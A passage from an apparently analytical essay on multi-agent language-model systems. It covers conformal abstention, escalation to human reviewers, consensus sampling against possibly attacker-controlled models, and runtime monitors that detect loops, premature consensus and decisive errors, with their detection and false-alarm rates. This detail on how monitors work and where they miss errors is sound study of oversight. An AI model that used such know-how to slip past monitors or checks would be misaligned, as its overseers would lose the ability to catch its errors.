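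The conformal method caught about 15 more wrong verdicts than the plain threshold but also escalated about 175 more correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict is at least roughly 13 times as bad as an escalation. In mathematics, the plain threshold was far better at catching errors, flagging 60% of the wrong verdicts and 6.3% of the correct ones. Two other rules, whose thresholds Wang and colleagues tuned on the old cases, also performed similarly to the conformal method.

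Wang and colleagues accept this, and base their argument on the guarantee and the list of alternatives. The guarantee limits how often the correct answer is missing from the list across all cases, but not how often the answer is wrong when the list has only one. A 5% miss rate across 1,000 clauses allows 50 misses. If only 62 clauses get a single answer, all 50 misses could be among them.

A post about the method, *Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, claims that when the system acts, "its probability of being wrong is bounded". In this example the bound would be 81%, which is too high to be useful.

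Hullman and colleagues warn that people also misread a guarantee that holds on average as one that holds for the case in front of them. Suppose 90% of the company's clauses are routine and the other 10% are unusual, and the unusual ones may well be those the company worries about. If the lists for routine clauses contain the correct answer 99% of the time, the method would still meet its 95% target even if the lists for unusual clauses contained it only 59% of the time.

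The guarantee also has conditions:

- **A fixed round.** The company must choose in advance the round at which it reads the list. Stopping as soon as one answer remains saves computation, but the guarantee no longer applies. When Wang and colleagues tested this shortcut, the group acted on 98.2% of mathematics questions and 6.2% of law questions. The law answers it gave before the last round were 90% right, but there were only about 30 of them.
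- **A closed list of answers.** Every test used multiple-choice questions. A committee that drafts a clause has no such list, and someone would first have to generate candidates.
- **New cases like the old ones.** If the company sets its threshold on supply contracts and then reviews leases, or if a court changes the law, the argument about ranks fails.

Results also vary between groups of models. When Wang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents, the method flagged 77.4% of wrong unanimous verdicts across five subjects. In physics, the lists contained the correct answer only 90.5% to 92.6% of the time, short of the 95% target. Falling somewhat short on a single test set is normal, but repeated tests with the original agents varied by much less than this shortfall.

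### The case against abstaining

A group that escalates 94% of its law questions leaves most of the work to somebody else. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) goes further and argues that a group of models should never abstain. It calls returning nothing "not acceptable" for ordinary work such as mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis.

Its target is an earlier method called Consensus Sampling, which protects against models that an attacker may control. One of n models, picked at random, proposes a response, and the program looks up the probability that every model gives to that response. If the designer assumes that s of the models are safe, the program accepts the response with probability

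(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities).

With three models and s = 2, a response always passes if every model gives it the same probability, and always fails if only one model would produce it. Probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60% give an acceptance rate of 15 / 30, or one half. If every proposal fails for a set number of rounds, the program abstains.

Reliable Consensus Sampling, the proposed replacement, keeps the rejected proposals. When the rounds run out, it takes those that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability among the n − s models that favour it most. It therefore always answers. In simulations where fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the results were:

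| | Consensus Sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Response from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Abstained | 71.8% | 0% |
| Response from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |

The paper reports the first two rows and describes the change as a large gain in safety. The third row, which follows by subtraction, shows that responses from unsafe models more than doubled. By the cost rule, the new method is better only if such a response is less than about 7.7 times as bad as an abstention. That seems plausible for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but I doubt many companies would accept it for one that controls payments.

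The new method is clearly better in one respect, since 83% of the responses users received came from safe models, compared with 72% under the older method. An abstention rate of 72% had improved reliability very little.

The safety proof is less reassuring than the simulations because it treats the chance that every round fails as negligible. The older method abstained in exactly those runs, which made up 72% of the total. A response also counts as "safe" here if a safe model produced it, whether or not the response was harmful, and the researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones.

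The paper is right that a system that abstains on most requests is of little use, but this only justifies abstaining less often. The argument is weakest for medical diagnosis, one of the paper's own examples, because a doctor is usually available to take over. The paper also sketches a compromise in which the program flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or answer. The cost rule would make that choice better, since a coin flip ignores how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

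### How well people handle escalated cases

Escalation helps only if the person does better than the group would have on the same cases. Among the roughly 1,575 verdicts that the conformal method flagged, the unanimous answer was right about 70% of the time. A lawyer who is right less often than that makes the results worse, even if they charge nothing. If the lawyer charges €200 per case and each mistake costs €2,000, the lawyer has to be right about 80% of the time to be worth calling.

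People may not reach that level on hard cases. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with predictions from an AI model. For half the clinicians, the program replaced predictions likely to do harm with the message "the model defers to you".

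Clinicians working alone made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time on conditions that the model tended to get wrong. The figure fell to 50% when they saw the model's wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left significantly more conditions untreated than when working alone, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

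The message should have been neutral, because the clinicians had to confirm before starting that they understood a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to treat. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that a person who receives an escalated case will judge it as if no AI had been involved. A lawyer who reads "the agents could not agree on a problem with this clause" might look less carefully for one.

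In one respect, the experiment also made deferral look better than it would in practice. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so about 89% of the predictions they hid were wrong. Only about 30% of the verdicts that the conformal method flagged were wrong, so a real filter would hide many correct answers that could have helped.

Experts can also share the group's mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a product that predicts which of two web page designs will win more customers. It polls one model 16 to 20 times and abstains on about half of the cases. Fifteen human experts who tried the same task agreed with each other fairly well (κ = 0.53), but their predictions were no better than chance, so handing them the cases the product abstained on would have gained nothing.

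The report comes from the product's vendor, which has little reason to publish the results of its own check. On new data, the panel was unanimous in 33 cases and right in 75.8% of them. Always choosing the new design would have been right in 93.9% of those cases. The sample is too small to establish whether the panel's confidence predicts its accuracy.

The volume of escalated cases also matters. If a company reviews 1,000 clauses a week and the program escalates 39% of them, a lawyer who can handle 200 a week falls another 190 behind each week. The clauses still waiting for review are undecided outcomes, regardless of how they are labeled.

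### Whether a shortlist helps

Conformal prediction gives the reviewer a list of plausible answers, which could save time or direct attention to the right place. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the correct answer equally often.

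On all three tasks, people with conformal lists were more accurate than people with no help or with a fixed list of the top three answers. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal lists didn't consistently make people faster.

The trial is good evidence that the lists help in general, but weaker evidence that they help with escalated cases. It gave people every case, including those where the list held a single answer. The lists helped most with these single-answer cases, which Wang and colleagues' system would have acted on without asking anyone. Accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, partly because the cases with longer lists were harder for everyone.

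Handing a case to a person can also lower accuracy. On two of the trial's three tasks, the model's first choice was more accurate than the people who used its lists. For emotions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. On kinds of objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to be less accurate with the lists than without them. The participants were members of the public, so a specialist might be less easily misled by a bad list.

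A list also gives no measure of how credible each answer is, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so the reader has to invent a way to choose between them. Adding the group's probabilities would fill that gap, but wrong probabilities could mislead a lawyer as the wrong predictions misled the clinicians. Having the lawyer write down a provisional answer before seeing the group's might guard against this, though none of these experiments tested it.

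A list of possible answers is more useful to the reviewer when it rules out more of them. On Wang and colleagues' law questions, the average list at the 95% target still contained 6.9 of the ten options. If the only possible answers are "valid" and "invalid", a list of two contains both, and the lawyer learns only that the group was unsure. It would be more useful to send the lawyer the clause or statute on which the agents disagreed.

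## What can a monitor detect while the agents are working?

Rules for abstaining apply once the agents have reached a verdict. A monitor that raises a warning during the run gives the agents or a person time to fix the problem before then. Timeouts, ties, repeated steps and returns to an earlier answer are all easy to detect from the log.

Agents that agree on a wrong answer leave the same kind of log as agents that agree on a right one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured how well agreement among repeated answers predicts whether the majority answer is correct. Across twelve settings with different models and benchmarks, the rank correlation was always positive but never above 0.6. For GPT-4.1 on the science benchmark GPQA, it was 0.20, even though the model's answers agreed strongly on average.

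To do better, a monitor needs information the votes don't contain, such as a tool result, a source or the reaction of a model that makes different mistakes. The company can also mix in clauses its lawyer has already settled. This shows how often the group is wrong in general, but not whether it is wrong about the current clause.

### Detecting repeated steps

*DeLoop* (2026) gives a definition of a loop that a program can check exactly. Let a_t be an agent's tool call at step t and o_t the result. The step's signature is

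x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t),

where κ removes differences in formatting. Step t is a repeat if an earlier step had the same signature. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found, so each search returned the same coordinates.

A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. But an agent that checks whether the lawyer has replied may get "no reply yet" five times for good reason, so a monitor has to tolerate some repeats. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose program skips the third identical call and inserts a warning to try another approach. The developers added this check after agents kept trying to read a file that didn't exist. A general limit on steps was too coarse to catch this.

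Exact matching misses a question that an agent repeats in different words, so it would probably have missed many of the loops in which agents kept asking colleagues for unavailable information.

Designers can also look for missing limits before the agents run. The tool in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches a system's code for loops and reports a loop only if three conditions hold: an agent's output can feed back into another pass, the passes use costly operations or accumulate data, and no effective limit covers the loop. A limit in the wrong place doesn't count; for example, capping each agent at ten turns won't end a run if a reviewer can send the work back indefinitely.

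### Predicting an error one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues tested whether a program could predict errors in a debate before they began. They used their 304 paired debates, in which a language model had marked the round where premature consensus began. It had also marked the start of two other errors:

- **Failed recovery after disagreement:** the agents never resolve a dispute on its merits, and it ends in a split, a vote or one side going quiet.
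- **Failed recovery after "unknown":** an agent gives no answer, then later gives none again or copies another agent's answer without engaging with its evidence.

After each round, a classifier predicted whether each of the three errors would begin in the next round. It used 40 features of the agents' answers and stated confidence, such as the size of the majority and the number of agents that had just switched. It did not use the text of their messages. The researchers tested it on one pair of debates at a time, after training it on the other pairs.

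The last row below is calculated from the published results.

| | Premature consensus | Failed recovery after disagreement | Failed recovery after "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, classifier | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, round number and vote split only | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, model judge | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Errors the classifier caught in time (recall) | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Classifier warnings that were correct (precision) | 60% | 52% | 88% |
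| Error-free debates that the classifier flagged | 36% | 53% | 4% |

Here, AUROC measures how well a method ranks rounds just before an error above other rounds, and a score of 0.5 again means chance. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on the warning threshold and how common the error is, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that 75% of warnings are correct.

The classifier missed between 26% and 31% of the errors, which doesn't fit the "very high recall" claimed in the paper's introduction. A simpler rule, which warned whenever the agents disagreed, caught 97% of the debates with premature consensus. But it also flagged about 93% of the other debates, so a company that followed it would interrupt nearly every debate.

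The model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, did little better than chance on the first two errors, even though it read the full messages. It could answer only yes or no, which limits its AUROC, and a stronger model might do better.

The 0.96 for failed recovery after "unknown" is less impressive than it looks because this error, by definition, occurs only after an "unknown" answer. A rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer caught 92% of these errors, and 74% of its warnings were correct. Compared with the classifier, the rule missed about seven errors instead of 24 but raised about 30 false alarms instead of nine. The company should use the simple rule if false alarms cause little trouble.

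Even a perfect forecast of premature consensus would be of limited use, because it was about as common in debates that ended in a right answer as in those that ended in a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues suggest that a warning should prompt the agents to check their evidence, but they didn't test whether this improves the answers.

### Stopping a run at its decisive error

A pipeline can go wrong at one step and build on the mistake for many more. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a failed run's decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could have saved the run. The paper's auditor reads the log so far after each step and either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the step and the agent responsible.

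They trained the auditor, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of logs that differed by one step. It had to output "continue" for the log that ended just before the decisive error and "alarm" for the log that included it. Some errors came from runs that had failed naturally, and several language models voted on where the decisive error was. The researchers planted other errors in successful runs. They report that the auditor scored 19.9% higher than the best commercial model they tested at identifying errors exactly, and that its guesses about the step were about three times as close.

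These tests probably underestimate the auditor's false alarm rate. To get clean examples of safe runs, Zhang and colleagues discarded successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a step that drifted from its goal. Real successful runs often contain mistakes that the agents later repair, and the auditor could easily mistake one for a decisive error. Their outside test set, Who&When, contains only failed runs, so they couldn't use it to measure how often the auditor would stop a run that was going to succeed.

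Checking every step also gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. If each step has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the monitor will stop about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of correct 50-step runs.

*Dream2Discern* (2026) instead trains a monitor to predict, after each step, whether the whole run will fail. That prediction is closer to what the company wants to know, because a mistake the agents will later fix shouldn't trigger an alarm.

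### Bringing in outside information

A second model can check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a verifier model reads the first model's answer and measures how unexpected the words are. The paper reports that this predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty on tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics. The advantage makes sense for confident errors, where the first model shows little uncertainty. But if both models share a misconception, for example about consumer law, the wrong answer won't be unexpected to the verifier either.

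*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) proposes a monitor that measures how similar the agents' explanations are in meaning. Low similarity suggests a conflict that the agents should examine. High similarity is less informative because agents can reason alike whether they are right or wrong, as in Patel's committees.

Despite the title, the paper doesn't report how often the monitor detects an error or raises a false alarm. It reports the results after two small models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, read each other's reasoning and a third, Llama 3.2, chose the final answer. The final answer was right on 94.0% of 266 quiz questions, compared with 92.1% for Gemma-2 alone (calculated from the published percentages). The process corrected 18 of Gemma-2's wrong answers but made 13 of its correct answers wrong, so the gain could easily be due to chance.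 On networking questions, it made more answers wrong than it corrected.

Even a monitor with the right information detects only the kinds of errors it checks for. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) paired a monitor that checked the timing of approvals with one that read the text of reports. The timing monitor missed an error in a report's content, and the text monitor missed absent and outdated approvals. Together they caught more than either did alone, but the researchers scripted the agents' actions, so the experiment gives no error rates for real agents.

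### Measuring how a debate went

When agents debate whether a city should close a street to cars, there may be no correct answer to check. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose measuring the discussion itself, using four scores:

- **Engagement:** how much agents change their positions.
- **Responsiveness:** how often agents move towards the rest of the group.
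- **Influence asymmetry:** how far one agent dominates the persuading.
- **Balance:** whether disagreement narrows gradually, without collapsing in one round or swinging back and forth.

For the first three, changes with good arguments count for more, and a language model rates the arguments. Influence asymmetry depends on p_a, agent a's share of all the influence:

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A, where H(p) = −Σ p_a log p_a

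and A is the number of agents. Equal influence gives 0, and one agent with all the influence gives 1. With three agents and shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, the result is about 0.42.

People compared pairs of debates about city planning or politics and chose the one with the better discussion. The average of the four measures favoured the debate they chose 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for whether the agents reached consensus. But the researchers had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, so the result shows that the formulas capture these qualities, not that debates with high scores lead to better decisions.

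A test on 100 MMLU-Pro questions is more informative because these questions have correct answers. The average score had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, since a group whose majority is wrong usually has to change some answers to recover, and engagement counts those changes.

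If used as alarms, the scores would also flag cases where the influential agent is right. If one contract agent finds an overriding statute and persuades the other two, influence asymmetry is 1, the same as if they had deferred to a confident mistake. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer. A high score therefore justifies checking the influential agent's source but not overruling the agent.

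### Broken steps that still lead to a right answer

In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) checked whether individual steps of a group's procedure worked as intended. In one task, three agents passed reports to a fourth, which chose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two others supported DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but both were copies of one news story. An admission step was supposed to count copies of the same story only once, so BETA should have won by 4 to 3. When Han broke this step, the count favoured DELTA by 6 to 4. The group still answered BETA, because the deciding agent noticed the copies itself.

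Han replayed each run from just before the chosen step, once unchanged, once with the step broken and once with it repaired. With the admission step broken, 43 of 72 runs still gave the right answer. Most of the other runs reached their text limit before answering. With a higher limit, 58 of 72 were right. The deciding agent's instructions repeated the rule about copies, so groups without this second safeguard might do much worse.

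A monitor that looks for broken steps can correctly flag one and still stop a run that was heading for the right answer. But ignoring the fault is risky, because the next agent to decide might not notice the copies.

Detection also depends on which records the monitor can see. A language model identified 26% of the broken steps when it saw only the agents' public messages and final action, and 63% when it also saw internal records, such as which reports the admission step had accepted. Han recommends that the monitor report whether the records prove a violation, rule one out, or are insufficient to tell.

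With a general prompt, the model handled the third case badly. It still claimed a definite finding 576 of 768 times after Han removed decisive records. With a prompt that stated what evidence each finding required, it did so in 53 of 533 usable outputs, but many outputs were missing. When Han removed only irrelevant records, the findings from the second prompt stayed the same in all 287 valid tests, but in only 13 of 28 on another developer's system. A company would therefore have to test such a monitor on its own logs.

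### Using the group's structure to find the fault

The way agents communicate gives a monitor some idea of which failures to look for. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 851 runs labelled with the MAST failure modes. In systems that passed work forward in layers, agents more often withheld or ignored information. Systems with a central coordinator had more problems with checking. In systems where agents read from a shared pool of messages, they more often departed from the task's requirements.

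Each of these structures came from only one software framework, so differences between the frameworks could explain the different results. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns when they varied the structure within one framework, which supports their interpretation.

They then gave a model judge a description of how the agents communicated, which failures were common in that structure and what those failures looked like. For a small judge, this raised the average F1 score across the 14 failure modes from 0.173 to 0.350. A larger judge improved only from 0.372 to 0.399. The small judge may have gained mainly from the information about which failures were common. The method diagnoses completed runs, and its scores are too low for a program to act on the diagnosis alone. A person could still use it to decide which messages to read first.

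### How many warnings are false

Most unanimous verdicts are right, so even a fairly good monitor will raise many false alarms. Suppose 14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, close to the rate in Wang and colleagues' debates. A monitor flags 70% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Right | 172 | 688 | 860 |
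| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 98 of the 270 warnings, or 36%, point to a wrong verdict. The general formula is

P(wrong | flagged) = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of verdicts that are wrong, h is the share of wrong verdicts flagged and f is the share of right verdicts flagged. If the monitor performed equally well in every subject, 62% of its warnings would be correct in law, where 32% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. In mathematics, where 5.3% were wrong, only 16% would be. A company that moves a monitor to a new kind of contract therefore can't assume that its warnings will be as reliable as before.

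Whether a precision of 36% is good enough depends on what the company does after a warning. If it pays a lawyer €200 to review the clause each time, it spends €54,000 to catch 98 wrong verdicts, or about €551 for each. This is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than €551 and the lawyer is always right. Searching for the relevant statute costs much less, so it makes sense to try that first and call the lawyer only if the search finds a conflict.

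Reopening the debate is riskier because it can spoil right answers. Suppose another round corrects 25% of the wrong verdicts it reopens and spoils 10% of the right ones. Reopening all 270 verdicts would correct about 24 and spoil about 17, for a net gain of seven. If the agents then failed to reach agreement a second time, some of the right verdicts would become undecided.

The table below matches each signal with a response suited to the likely failure. Researchers have tested few of these responses as reactions to a live warning, so a company should first try them on cases with known answers.

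| Signal | Failure it indicates | Response | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool call and result three times | Stalled run | Skip the call and prompt for another approach | Interrupts an agent that is waiting for a slow result |
| Tie or round limit | Undecided outcome | Send a person the competing answers and reasons | Ends a debate that would have settled, or overloads the reviewer |
| Agents keep switching answers | Endless debate | Stop it and take a vote among fresh agents | Turns a visible stall into a wrong verdict |
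| An agent answers "unknown" | Missing information | Look up the missing fact, then ask again | The agent guesses |
| Agreement after an early split | Wrong consensus | Check the disputed point against a source | Delays many correct verdicts |
| A source or test contradicts the verdict | Wrong verdict | Hold the verdict until someone resolves the conflict | An outdated source blocks a correct verdict |
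| A second model finds the answer surprising | Confident error | Look for independent evidence | Flags unusual but correct answers |
| Two reports share one source | Evidence counted twice | Count the source once and decide again | Merges reports that were independent |
| One agent has most of the influence | Possible conformity | Check that agent's evidence | Holds up an agent that is right |
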